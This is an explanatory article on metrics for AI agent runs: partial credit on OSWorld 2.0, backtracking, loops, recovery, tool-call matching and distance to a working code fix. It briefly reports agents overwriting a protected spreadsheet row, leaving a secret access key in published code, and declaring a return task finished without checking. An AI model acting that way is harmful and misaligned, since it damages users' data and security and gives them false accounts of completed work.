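The best-known benchmark with partial scores is OSWorld 2.0 (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Its 108 desktop tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, some 48 times as long as those in the first OSWorld. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account, matching them with bank charges, and recovering the employee's details from an old report. A new email can change the requirements while the agent is working.

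Tasks have an average of 27.25 weighted checkpoints, which test the final state even though they closely resemble key steps. When the agent stops, the evaluator reads the data stored by the websites and the files the agent has produced, then tests them against all the checkpoints in no particular order. Programs do most of the testing. Model judges account for 11.53% of the total score and assess things such as whether an email suits its context.

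*RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that explore unfamiliar software, gives the formulas for the two published scores. If s_i is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks:

- Partial = 100 · Σ s_i / N
- Binary = 100 · (number of tasks with s_i = 1) / N

In the June 2026 paper, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The completed tasks account for 20.6 points of the partial score. The other 34.2 points come from the 79.4% of tasks that it didn't complete, so its average score on those was about 43%, which doesn't suggest that it almost finished many of them.

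The checkpoints within a task also tend to pass or fail together, because some tasks are easier than others and one missed email can spoil several fields of a form. If each of 27 checkpoints had an independent 54.8% chance of passing, the agent would complete fewer than one task in ten million. Twenty-seven checkpoints therefore provide much less information than 27 independent tests would.

Scores have risen considerably since June. Claude Opus 5 now leads the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, with 44.33% of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.67%. By the same calculation, it averages about 60% on the tasks it doesn't complete. Newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, have no entry yet.

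The leading score needs some caution because a second entry for Claude Opus 5 with the same settings has 31.43% and 68.31%, and the page doesn't explain the difference. The leading run may also leave some tasks out, since 44.33% matches 43 tasks out of 97 but no whole number of tasks out of 108. Yuan and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only within one release of the benchmark, because fixes to tasks and websites can change them. *RSIAgent* used the August release and only 82 of the tasks, so its results don't belong in the same ranking.

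### Why partial credit is not coverage

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints that an agent satisfies. This has the same form as coverage, but it counts parts of a result rather than steps.

For the lamp task, such checkpoints might be that the cart contains a desk lamp, that the lamp is blue, and that it is the cheapest blue one. A and C would pass all three, and B would pass none. These checkpoints separate the two runs that coverage and precision can't, and they don't penalise C for its shortcut. But like the end-point check, they give B no credit for reaching a sorted list of blue lamps.

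When an agent undoes its own work, AgentBoard's progress rate still gives credit for that work, but a check of the final state does not. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Checking the final state catches this damage, but a list of key steps would catch it only if it included checking that the row was intact.

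An agent can also produce the right state without using the interface. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or direct calls to the software in 78% of its runs, compared with about 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. Key steps defined by button clicks and page visits would miss most of that work. A result check can give full credit for it, but can't show whether the agent read the expense rules or guessed the account code correctly.

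### Progress that success rates miss

Coverage is most useful when hardly any agent succeeds. On A3's 30 hard tasks, all six agents had a success rate of zero, but their coverage ranged from 8.6% for GPT-4o to 41.8% for UI-TARS, a model trained to operate software.

WindowsWorld shows the same thing on its hardest feasible tasks, which require the agent to make decisions across several apps. Working from screenshots alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-Plus completed none of the 50 tasks, and their key-step coverage was 2.3%, 5.5% and 10.7%, respectively. These agents are now a year old, but the same problem will arise with newer agents on any new benchmark that is hard enough.

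A list of checkpoints can also show where agents first go wrong. Li and colleagues recorded the first checkpoint that each run failed on the 130 feasible multi-app tasks. Gemini 3 Pro failed the first checkpoint in 39.2% of runs, and Gemini 3 Flash in 23.1%. Flash's first failure was at one of the first three checkpoints in 70.8% of runs, so it usually went wrong well before the end. A plain average would not show this because an agent can miss an early checkpoint and still pass later ones.

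### High coverage, poor results

Coverage can stay about the same while tasks become much harder to complete. On A3, UI-TARS's coverage was 40.1% on medium tasks and 41.8% on hard ones, but its LLM-judged success rate fell from 15.6% to zero. This is probably because A3's designers made tasks harder partly by adding essential states. Each added state may be no harder to reach than the others, but the agent has to reach all of them to succeed.

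Plain coverage also gives easy and difficult steps the same credit. In the flight example, an agent that opens Booking.com and gets stuck has already earned 1/7, as much as it would for setting the correct date. Counting actions doesn't reliably correct for this. Li and colleagues compared single-app tasks with multi-app tasks, both needing a minimum of roughly 11 actions. Coverage was 65.7% on the single-app tasks and 35.1% on the multi-app tasks, which suggests that moving information between apps is harder than its share of the actions implies.

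Actions between key steps don't affect the coverage score. An agent could open 20 wrong lamps before the right one and still match run A's 5/5. On the hardest feasible tasks in WindowsWorld, Gemini 3 Flash with both screenshots and a list of screen elements took about 14 more steps in failed runs than in successful ones. Coverage doesn't reflect those extra steps, and it wouldn't reflect a harmful one either, such as sending a draft to the wrong person. OSWorld 2.0's partial score also leaves out harmful side effects, which the benchmark reports separately. For example, one agent published a code project as requested but left a secret access key in it.

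An agent with a higher partial score doesn't always complete more tasks. In the June results for OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%, with both allowed several actions per step) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Similarly, high step coverage doesn't always mean a high completion rate. Gemini 3 Flash, the best agent on WindowsWorld, covered 50.3% of checkpoints but completed 20.4% of tasks. Those tasks include 12 impossible ones, for which coverage isn't defined and the agent should report that it can't proceed. Excluding them raises the completion rate only to 20.7%.

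The value of unfinished work depends on the task. Someone who asked for ten photos to be renamed may be happy with nine, but an expense claim with nine correct fields and the wrong amount still has to be corrected. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that built a plausible 3D model of a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. The agent read the dimensions and created the right kind of part, but it got the geometry wrong, so the model couldn't be used to make the bracket.

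## Backtracking, loops and recovery

The backtracking ratio is the share of steps that return to an earlier state or undo earlier work. It captures detours that key-step coverage misses. In run A of the lamp example, the agent opened a wrong lamp at step 4 and went back to the list at step 5. A's ratio is 1/7 (14%) if only step 5 counts, and 2/7 (29%) if step 4 counts too. The agent never backtracked in runs B and C, so both have a ratio of zero, even though B failed and C succeeded.

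### What counts as turning back

The choice between those two scores matters more on longer detours. Suppose the agent went from the wrong lamp to its reviews and then to a reviewer's profile before noticing the mistake. If it clicks a link straight back to the list, it makes one return in nine steps and undoes three, so the ratio is 1/9 counting only the return, or 4/9 counting the undone steps as well. If it presses the back button three times, each press counts as a return because it leads to a page the agent has already seen, and the ratio is 3/11 or 6/11.

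Some benchmarks measure how often an agent returns to a place. *MNIST-PRO* (2026), in which agents explore a picture of a handwritten digit that they can see only in part, reports a revisit rate, which is the number of revisits divided by the number of moves. Other benchmarks measure repeated actions. The redundant action rate in *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026) is the percentage of unnecessary actions that repeat something the agent has already tried. Run A would score zero because its seven actions were all different.

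An evaluator can also count explicit back and undo commands. This is the easiest method because it needs only a log of actions, but it misses many returns. An agent can get back to a list by closing a tab, clicking a link at the top of the page or retyping the address. The method also counts some back commands that aren't returns, since pressing Back on an Android phone may only close the keyboard.

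| What counts | Run A | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that return to an earlier state | 1/7 | a test for whether two states are the same |
| Returns and the steps they undo | 2/7 | the same test, and a rule for which steps a return undoes |
| Back and undo commands | 1/7 | a log of actions |
| Unnecessary repeated actions | 0/7 | a test for whether two actions are the same, and a judgement of need |

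Some papers report the share of runs that contain at least one return. For the three lamp runs this is 1/3, and it would still be 1/3 if run A had gone back 20 times. The share of runs can be far higher than the share of steps that are returns, so the two aren't comparable.

### Recognising an earlier state

Counting how often an agent returns to an earlier state requires a test for whether two states are the same. *TIDE* (2026), a set of measures for diagnosing agents' runs, uses exact text comparison in text environments. For screenshots, it uses CLIP, a model that converts an image into a list of numbers, and treats two screens as the same state if their similarity is at least 0.999.

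A strict test, which requires identical screenshots, misses real returns to an earlier page. When run A goes back to the list of lamps, the page may have a new "recently viewed" row, a different advertisement or a pop-up about a sale. The list may also have scrolled back to the top, so the screen shows different lamps.

A loose test makes the opposite mistake of treating different screens as the same. The version of CLIP used here shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels, so ticking a small checkbox may hardly change its output, and the evaluator would record progress as a return to an earlier screen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, try to avoid both errors in GraceBench, a phone benchmark that maps each app as a graph of screens. They ignore prices, view counts and other text that changes by itself, but keep two screens separate if they differ in a way that matters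 to the task, such as an open pop-up or a different tab. Ignoring prices would be a mistake in a task that depends on a price.

Even a perfect comparison of screens can give the wrong answer about whether an agent has restored an earlier state. Suppose an agent puts the wrong lamp in the cart and presses Back. It sees the same list as before, but the lamp is still in the cart. The agent could instead remove the lamp on the cart page, which undoes the mistake without returning to the list. Only the shop's own records can reliably show whether the addition was undone in each case.

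Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, added obstacles to 519 browser tasks. In some tasks, the server returns a temporary error, and the right response is to wait and try again. The retry repeats an action on an unchanged page, so a simple count of repeated actions would include it as a wasted step. Yin and colleagues call waiting and retrying "patience" and separate it from backtracking, which they define as noticing a blocked path, returning to an earlier decision and trying an alternative. They class a failed run as a "retry loop" only if it contains at least five identical actions in a row.

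### Loops

A return becomes a loop when the agent repeats the same detour. *TIDE* defines this in three stages:

- A cycle is a stretch of the run from state s_i to a later state s_j, where s_i = s_j and no state repeats in between. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of one step.
- A loop is a cycle that comes directly after an identical cycle, with the same states and the same actions.
- The loop ratio is LR = Σ (j − i) / total actions, where the sum covers the loops only.

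Run A contains one cycle, from the list to the wrong lamp and back. The cycle is never repeated, so the loop ratio is zero. If the agent had opened the same wrong lamp and gone back a second time, the ratio would be 2/9, or 22%. An agent that opened three different wrong lamps would also have a loop ratio of zero, because each detour was new, but its backtracking ratio would be at least 3/11.

The formula overcounts longer loops. Suppose an agent opens the same lamp from a list and goes back four times, taking eight steps. Six of those steps repeat the first round trip, so the ratio should be 6/8. But the trip from the lamp to the list and back is also a cycle, and the formula adds the four steps that repeat it, which gives 10/8. The published pseudocode misses two-step loops entirely because it compares each cycle only with the one that ended most recently, which in such a loop is always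 the overlapping one. A reimplementation should count each repeated step once.

Exact matching of actions also fails to detect some loops. For example, an agent that keeps missing a button and clicks one pixel further right each time never repeats an action exactly.

Zhang and colleagues measure something narrower, the loop burden rate:

LBR = Σ |L| / Σ |D|

L is the set of steps in a run that belong to a detected loop, and D is the set of all steps in that run, including waiting but excluding the final declaration that the task is complete. Both sums cover only the runs that contain a loop, so an agent that spends half of one run in a loop and never loops in 99 others has a loop burden of 50%. If all 100 runs were the same length, loops would take up only 0.5% of the agent's steps. The loop burden therefore needs to appear next to the share of runs that contain a loop.

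How often agents loop doesn't reliably show which of two agents is better. On recorded runs from the OSWorld desktop benchmark, *TIDE* reports that GPT-4o, paired with a small model that located the click targets, spent 36.8% of its steps in loops, against 1.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet the GPT-4o pair scored higher (15.8 against 8.4) on a metric that averages the share of tasks solved by each step across the step budget. Among the pair's runs, those without loops scored 29.5 and those with loops scored 6.6. Loops may have caused some of the failures, but hard tasks can also cause both loops and failures.

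These models date from 2024 and 2025, and *TIDE* found very few loops in the largest models it tested on text-based tasks. In the WebShop shopping simulation, the loop ratio was 36.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 5.7% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Models also tended to choose actions with more certainty during loops than at other steps, which suggests that they often repeated a failed action because they still rated it as the right choice.

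### Recovery

Backtracking means returning to an earlier state. A recovery starts with a deviation, a step that leaves every path the reference accepts, and ends when the agent is back on an accepted path. Either can happen without the other. An agent that opens the wrong lamp's page can recover by clicking a link there to the right one, and an agent can go back to check a price and then continue as planned, with no deviation to correct.

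Zhang and colleagues define three measures of recovery. N_dev is the number of times the agent deviated and N_succ is the number of those deviations from which it returned to an accepted path:

- Recovery success rate: RSR = N_succ / N_dev.
- Average recovery latency: the mean of t_rec − t_dev over successful recoveries, where t_dev is the first step of the deviation and t_rec is the step that returns to an accepted path.
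- Recovery ability: RA = Σ c_i / N_dev, where c_i = 1 / max(1, latency) if the agent recovered from deviation i and 0 if it didn't.

Run A deviated at step 4 and returned at step 5, so its latency is 1 and its other two scores are 100%. Runs B and C had nothing to recover from, provided the reference accepts C's shortcut. Zhang and colleagues leave such runs out of the averages, so an agent gets no credit for a skill it never had to use.

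Suppose another agent deviates four times. It recovers from the first three deviations after one, two and four steps, and never recovers from the last. Its recovery success rate is 75%, its average latency is 2.3 steps and its recovery ability is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/4, or 44%. The average latency excludes the unrecovered deviation, so it can look good for an agent that recovers only from easy mistakes. Recovery ability includes that failure, but a four-step recovery scores only a quarter as much as a one-step recovery, even if the agent goes on to complete the task.

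All three measures depend on which mistakes the agent makes. A good agent may make only a few, difficult mistakes and look worse at recovery than an agent that often presses a wrong button and corrects it. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by giving every agent the same mistakes. They took failed desktop runs, located the action that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated errors before it. The test replays the run up to and including that action, plus 0, 1, 3 or 5 further steps, then the agent must take over and finish the task.

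Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 55.1% of tasks when it took over right after the mistake, but only 33.5% when it took over five steps later. GPT-5.1, paired with the small model Jedi-7B, fell from 55.8% to 29.1%. These rates partly reflect general skill, because an agent that couldn't have done the task anyway also fails, so the decline is a better measure of recovery than the rates themselves. Bu and colleagues suggest that the rates fall because the software is further from the goal after the extra steps, and because those steps in the history mislead the agent.

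The study also measured how often agents recognised the mistake immediately after taking over. Qwen3-VL-Plus did so in 65.4% of cases and the GPT-5.1 pair in 34.6%, although they completed similar shares of tasks right after the mistake. A model judged recognition from the agent's written output, so an agent that fixed a mistake without mentioning it may not have been counted as recognising it.

### Flagging only indefensible steps

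*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) flags only steps that no reasonable strategy would include, and it uses no reference path. The agent moves around a grid that is mostly hidden at first. Some cells contain subtasks, which the agent may have to complete in a certain order. The subtasks have meaningless names, so the agent can't use general knowledge to guess where to go.

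At each step, the evaluator lists the cells that would be useful destinations. A subtask is ready if the agent knows the subtask's location and has met its prerequisites.

| Situation | Useful destinations |
|---|---|
| no subtask is ready | any unexplored cell the agent knows of |
| the final goal is ready | the goal's cell |
| other subtasks are ready, nothing is left to explore | the cells of those subtasks |
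| other subtasks are ready, some cells are unexplored | both kinds of cell |

A step is an error if it neither enters a useful cell nor gets closer to one. This rule alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two unexplored cells, because every step takes it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score", which covers the path since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a subtask:

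S = c + e + n

- c = |E| − |V| + 1 is the number of independent closed circuits in the path, where V is the set of cells visited and E is the set of connections used.
- e = Σ max(m − 2, 0) over all connections, where m is how often the agent crossed each one.
- n = Σ max(m − 2, 0) over all cells, where m is how often the agent visited each one.

If there are several useful destinations, a step that raises S is an error even if it takes the agent closer to one of them. The allowance of two comes from graph theory, where the best methods for exploring an unknown network cross each connection at most twice, once on the way in and once on the way out. An agent can therefore back out of a dead end without penalty, but one that paces between two cells gets an error on its third crossing.

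The evaluator then labels each error as an exploration error if the agent needed to find something new, an exploitation error if it needed to use what it already knew, or both if either would have been reasonable. Across 13 models, success fell steeply as exploration errors rose (R² = 0.947 on a logarithmic scale of errors) but was almost unrelated to exploitation errors (R² = 0.006). The design of the task accounts for part of this, because an agent cannot complete a subtask it never finds.

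The method would be hard to transfer to ordinary software. The evaluator would need to know every place the agent could still explore and how far away it was, and many actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. The measure also detects wasted movement rather than bad choices. It would record no errors in run A. Opening the wrong lamp's page would count as progress because the agent had never seen it, and going back would bring the agent closer to other unopened lamps.

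### Mistake, repair or search

Backtracking was already ambiguous before agents could use a browser well. DUET, a 2022 navigation agent, followed written directions through photographed buildings and kept a map that let it return to places it had seen earlier. When it went back, it might have been correcting a wrong turn or checking one route before choosing another.

Some training methods encourage agents to backtrack. *Learning to Explore* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent takes an action, looks at the result, rolls back and chooses again. The reward depends partly on how good the second choice is, so an action that was wrong but informative can still earn credit. Each time the agent does this, the log records another return to an earlier state.

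Backtracking too rarely can also be a fault. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave models a limited number of tries to find the highest point of a hidden landscape. The models often settled on a nearby peak early and spent most of their remaining tries around it. Simple programs with fixed rules for exploring did better on all the study's tasks.

Other returns come from poor memory. On the easier level of *MNIST-PRO*, Gemini 3.6 Flash's revisit rate fell from 16.3% to 6.1% when it received a grid map instead of a text description. Park and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave GPT-4.1 a structured record of the map and its subtasks. Its exploration errors fell from 0.297 to 0.053 per step on which exploring was an option, and its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%. So an agent's backtracking can change greatly even when the model stays the same. But a map isn't always enough. GPT-5.6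 Terra had one on the harder level of *MNIST-PRO* and still had a revisit rate of 46.1%.

*BEAP-AGENT* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) adds backtracking to a desktop agent by treating a task as a search through a tree of screens. After each action, a component called the Tracker decides whether to continue, stop or backtrack. To backtrack, the agent uses its history to return to an earlier screen, records the failed route and makes a new plan that avoids it. Wu and colleagues' phone agent, BacktrackAgent, could undo only its last action, but Lu and colleagues found that a mistake often became apparent only several steps later.

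On OSWorld, the agent backtracked in 35.8% of tasks. It returned to a valid state in 65.5% of attempts, as judged by its own Tracker, and an attempt took 2.72 steps on average. If each affected run contained one attempt, backtracking took about one step per task on average (0.358 × 2.72), or 2% of the steps in 50-step runs and 10% in 10-step runs. The share of steps spent backtracking would then be far smaller than the share of tasks that involved it.

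With backtracking, the agent completed 28.2% of 369 tasks, compared with 26.3% without it. That is a gain of about 7 tasks, although roughly 132 triggered backtracking. Chance could account for much of this small difference. Still, the version that backtracked more did at least no worse, which would be surprising if backtracking were simply a sign of failure.

Yin and colleagues provide contrary evidence. They ran each task once on a normal website and once with a planted obstacle that a competent person could work around. On tasks where the workaround was to backtrack, the obstacle lowered the success rates of six agents that read web pages as text by 26 to 38 percentage points. On these tasks, failed runs were longer than successful ones for five of the six agents, by 2.4 steps on average. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents tried to recover but failed.

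The extra length of failed runs is weak evidence of backtracking. They could also be longer because the agent retried the same action, worked on a harder task or continued until the 40-step limit. Five agents out of six isn't a strong pattern either, since six coin tosses give at least five heads about one time in nine.

In one of their examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return a purchase to an online shop. The website displayed a false confirmation without recording the request, and the agent declared the task finished at step 5. The run was short and had no detours, but it failed because the agent didn't go back to check the order.

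### One ratio, several explanations

Three agents could all search, filter, sort, open a lamp, go back, open a different lamp and add it to the cart, but for different reasons:

| Why the agent went back | Backtracking ratio | Action precision |
|---|---|---|
| it had opened the wrong lamp by mistake (run A) | 1/7 | 5/7 |
| the cheapest lamp's page showed that blue was sold out | 1/7 | 7/7 |
| it had opened a dearer lamp to check a price that the list already showed | 1/7 | 5/7 |

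All three have a loop ratio of zero. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to judge whether the step before the return was reasonable given what the agent could see, and whether the agent learned anything from it. This requires labelling individual steps, which isn't necessary for simply counting returns.

Without those labels, the backtracking ratio measures only the share of a run that the agent spent retracing its steps. If two agents do the same tasks and the evaluator uses the same test for returns, the ratio can show which one retraced more, but not which one made more mistakes. A ratio of zero can mean that the agent had nothing to repair, as in run C, or that it gave up, as in run B.

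## Tool-calling and coding agents

Tool-calling and coding agents can work without a screen. A tool-calling agent picks a function by name and fills in its arguments, as in `add_to_cart(item=23)`, while a coding agent edits the files of a software project. Both leave text logs, so the evaluator doesn't have to judge whether a click hit the right button or whether two screenshots show the same page. The evaluator still needs rules for what counts as a match, because two calls can differ in a single argument and the same bug can have many fixes.

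### Precision and recall over tool calls

The reference annotation for a tool-calling agent is usually a list of expected calls. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines pass-or-fail versions of the exact, in-order and any-order matching rules already described for clicks. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. Recall is therefore the same as key-step coverage if every call on the list is required.

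Suppose the web shop offers functions instead of pages, and sells two blue desk lamps, items 17 and 23. Item 23 is cheaper. The reference has four calls and the agent makes six:

| | Reference | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search("desk lamp", colour="blue")` | `search("desk lamp", colour="blue")` |
| 2 | `get_price(item=17)` | `get_price(item=23)` |
| 3 | `get_price(item=23)` | `get_price(item=17)` |
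| 4 | `add_to_cart(item=23)` | `get_price(item=17)` |
| 5 | | `get_reviews(item=23)` |
| 6 | | `add_to_cart(item=23, gift_wrap=false)` |

The agent checks the prices in the opposite order, checks one of them twice, reads some reviews and turns off a gift-wrap option that was already off. It puts the right lamp in the cart, but its scores depend on how closely its arguments must match the reference and on whether several of its calls can match the same reference call.

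| Arguments | Exact | In order | Any order | Precision, each reference call used once | Precision, reuse allowed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignored | fail | pass | pass | 4/6 | 5/6 | 4/4 |
| extra arguments allowed | fail | fail | pass | 4/6 | 5/6 | 4/4 |
| identical | fail | fail | fail | 3/6 | 4/6 | 3/4 |

Precision for this run ranges from 50% to 83%. Repeating a call can even raise precision if several of the agent's calls can match the same reference call. With extra arguments allowed, an agent that checked the price of item 17 another 20 times would score 25/26, or 96%. It would score 4/26, or 15%, if each reference call could be matched only once. Google Cloud's definition, read literally, allows repeated matches because it counts the agent's calls that "also appear" in the reference.

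*ARCHER* (2026), a study of small models that reason with a calculator, also checks only whether a call matches one in the reference, but it includes the call's position in the match. Most repeated calls therefore get no credit. If the position must be identical, though, an early extra call shifts the later calls so that they no longer match, as in exact matching.

*BADGER* (2026), a framework for testing business agents, scores surplus calls separately because such agents often sent the same request to a search tool several times. The score is 1 − |E|/|T|, where T is the list of tools the agent called and E contains the entries left over after matching each expected tool once. For the lamp run, this is 1 − 2/6, or 67%, which equals precision when arguments are ignored and each reference call can be matched only once.

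When each reference call can be used only once, precision can depend on how calls are paired. Suppose the reference contains a search for "lamp" and a search for "lamp" in blue, and the agent makes both searches but does the blue one first. If extra arguments are allowed, a program that takes the first available match pairs the agent's blue search with the plain reference search. The agent's plain search then can't match the remaining reference search, which requires a colour, so precision falls to 1/2 although the agent made exactly the right calls. *AuditKIT* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing the pairing with the most matches, and reports finding the first-match method in the scoring code of three existing tools, including the widely used BFCL benchmark.

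### Comparing the arguments

Comparing tool calls by name, without their arguments, can hide serious mistakes. In Google Cloud's sample data, the reference turns off device 2 and the agent turns off device 3, yet precision and recall are both 100% if only the names are compared. In a second sample, the agent looks up the wrong user's preferences but then sets the living room to 23 degrees, the same temperature as in the reference. Precision and recall are both 50% when arguments are compared, but checking the thermostat would not reveal the mistake.

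Some benchmarks score tool names and arguments separately, so a developer can tell whether the agent chose the wrong tool or gave it the wrong arguments. *Agent WARPP* (2025) computes precision and recall from tool names and reports the share of arguments the agent filled in correctly. *T1-Bench* (2026) adds a third test, which runs each reference call and looks for an identical output anywhere in the agent's conversation, so it can match two differently worded calls that fetch the same record. To pass, an agent needs full recall of tools and arguments and must reproduce every reference output. Precision isn't part of the pass rule, so surplus calls don't cause a failure by themselves.

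Another option is to accept arguments that are nearly the same. *UniToolCall* (2026) first looks for an exact match after standardising the format. If that fails, it accepts a call with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. This is again dangerous for bank transfers. "transfer amount 1000 account 5521" scores 0.8 against the same text with 100 instead of 1000, so the rule would accept the wrong amount.

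### Order and simultaneous calls

*Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), recommends exact matching when any departure from the expected calls is a failure, in-order matching when certain key calls must happen in order, and any-order matching for cases such as five searches on one subject. Exact matching is the default. Each request to the agent scores 1 or 0, so the lamp run would score 0, the same as an agent that made no calls.

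Tool-calling agents can also make several calls at once, which someone clicking through a website can't. The two price checks in the lamp task are independent, so an agent could send them together. Adding a lamp to the cart has to wait for the prices. Arora and colleagues therefore divide the reference into turns and define two further measures:

- **Parallel recall** is the share of reference turns with two or more calls that the agent reproduced within a single turn. It is low when an agent makes independent calls one by one.
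- **Parallel precision** covers the agent's turns that contain at least two matched calls. It is the share of those turns whose matched calls all belong to one reference turn, and it is low when an agent sends a call before it has the information the call depends on.

An agent that sent all four lamp calls at once would have 100% parallel recall and 0% parallel precision. It would have chosen a lamp before seeing either price. Arora and colleagues stress that all these scores measure how closely an agent follows the reference, and that an agent can still complete the task slowly, making one call at a time.

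### Measuring the distance to a working fix

A list of expected calls is a poor reference for a coding agent, because one agent may fix a bug in a single edit while another reaches the same fix in five, using different commands. In *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) instead replay a run's edits one at a time and, after each edit, measure how far the code is from the nearest fix known to pass the tests.

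The comparison uses changed lines. Each line that a fix adds or removes counts as one item, identified by its file, its text and whether it was added or removed. Replacing one line therefore gives two items. If d(t) is the set of lines the agent has changed by time t, and P is the set of changed lines in one verified fix, the distance is

D(t) = 1 − max |d(t) ∩ P| / |P|

with the maximum taken over all the verified fixes. D starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the agent has reproduced every changed line of one fix. The fraction is key-step coverage with changed lines as the key steps, scored against whichever reference suits the agent best.

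The verified fixes came mostly from the agents. Gupta and colleagues ran 21 models five times on each task in SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-Bench Pro. They added every patch that passed the tests to the reference set, merging near-duplicates. On SWE-bench Verified, 474 of the 500 tasks had at least one successful run, and these tasks averaged about 82 successes each. The other 26 tasks had only the fix supplied with the benchmark.

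The replay has to follow undo commands and Git commands that restore old files, because an agent often removes its own work that way. Gupta and colleagues don't count it as backtracking when an agent briefly sets its changes aside to run a test and then restores them. Their program can't replay every edit, so the intermediate states are only approximate when an agent writes a script that rewrites a file.

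Extra lines don't affect D, since a correct fix may include harmless comments or tidying. As with other coverage scores, this means D doesn't penalize harmful additions, such as a line that breaks something else.

### Backtracking in code

Gupta and colleagues call an edit local backtracking if it increases D. They define three summaries, in which ΔD is the change in distance from one edit to the next:

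- **Backtrack fraction** is the share of runs with at least one edit for which ΔD > 0.
- **Backtrack-edit fraction** is the number of edits with ΔD > 0 divided by the number of edits that changed D at all.
- **Uphill mass** is the sum of all increases in D divided by the sum of all changes, ignoring their sign.

Two of their examples show how the three metrics differ. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed a bug in Django, a web framework, in three edits that lowered D from 1 to 0.67, 0.5 and 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, with its first edit, but then restored the original file, changed a different line and finally put the first fix back. These four edits took D from 1 to 0, 1, 0.5 and 0. D increased in one of the two runs, so the backtrack fraction is 1/2. One of the seven edits that changed D increased it, so the backtrack-edit fraction is 1/7, or 14%. D moved by 4 in total,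 of which 1 was upwards, so the uphill mass is 25%.

After finding a working fix, Gemini returned to the original code to check how it behaved on a harder test, which led to a second bug that the task hadn't mentioned. In a run by Gemini 3 Flash on another Django task, the first edit matched a known fix exactly, but the second replaced it with a longer condition that shared only one of the 12 changed lines. D rose from 0 to 0.92, and the run failed. Both runs count as backtracking under all three measures.

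The full study covers 38 models and about 154,000 runs on four benchmarks. It has no backtracking figures for one of them, Terminal-Bench 2, whose tasks don't come with fixes in a form that the method can compare. For the other three, the published backtrack-edit fractions cover successful runs only:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.9% (GPT-5.2-codex) | 16.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
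| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 0.3% (GPT-5.2-codex) | 5.9% (Grok 4.2) |
| Deep-SWE | 113 | 0.2% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The share of runs with any backtracking is much higher. On SWE-bench Verified, it is 2% for GPT-5.2-codex and 36% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Backtrack-edit fractions are not comparable between benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 14.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 1.7% on SWE-Bench Pro. Many fixes in SWE-bench Verified are so small that one edit can complete or remove the whole fix. Larger tasks need changes in several files, and an agent usually edits one file at a time, so a single edit rarely undoes much.

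On SWE-bench Verified, agents with nearly the same success rate backtracked at very different rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved 80.8% of tasks, with backtrack-edit fractions of 14.2% and 9.4%. GPT-5.4 solved 80.2%, with a fraction of 1.3%. A separate count of explicit undo and restore commands ranked the agents almost identically, so the differences probably don't come from the distance measure alone.

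Gupta and colleagues conclude that backtracking is roughly independent of the success rate, but across the 24 models in their SWE-bench Verified results, models that backtracked more tended to solve slightly more tasks (a correlation of about +0.4). With 24 models from a handful of families, this correlation could easily be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out failed runs, including those in which an agent found a fix and lost it, so it can't show whether backtracking helps or harms a given run.

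### Correct fixes outside the known set

A correct fix can look wrong if it differs from every known fix. A different variable name makes a line count as missing, and a fix in another function may share no lines with any known one. Gupta and colleagues first tried scoring each run only against fixes from other runs, but some runs whose patches passed the tests still ended with scores well above zero.

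They solve this by adding each successful run's own final patch to its reference set, so every success ends at D = 0. This also affects the distances earlier in the run. In the Astropy run, the change for the second bug lowered D from 1 to 0.5, although it matched no line of the benchmark's own fix. This is probably because the agent's final patch contained both changes, so half of it was already in place. Any change that an agent keeps can therefore count as progress, even if the task didn't need it.

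Failed runs get no such correction, because their final patches aren't known to be correct. An agent that runs out of time halfway through a sound fix that differs from the reference fixes can end with D close to 1, as if it had achieved nothing. This is most likely on hard tasks, where the reference set is smallest. On SWE-Bench Pro, 169 of the 731 tasks had no successful run, so the only reference was the benchmark's own fix.

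### Testing the measures against success

In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to choose good coding runs for training other agents. They had far too many runs to read, so they looked for measures that a program could compute from the log without a reference or an LLM judge. To choose among these measures, they paired successful and failed runs on the same task and calculated each measure's concordance, the share of pairs in which the successful run gets the higher score. A measure unrelated to success should have a concordance of about 0.5 if ties are rare.

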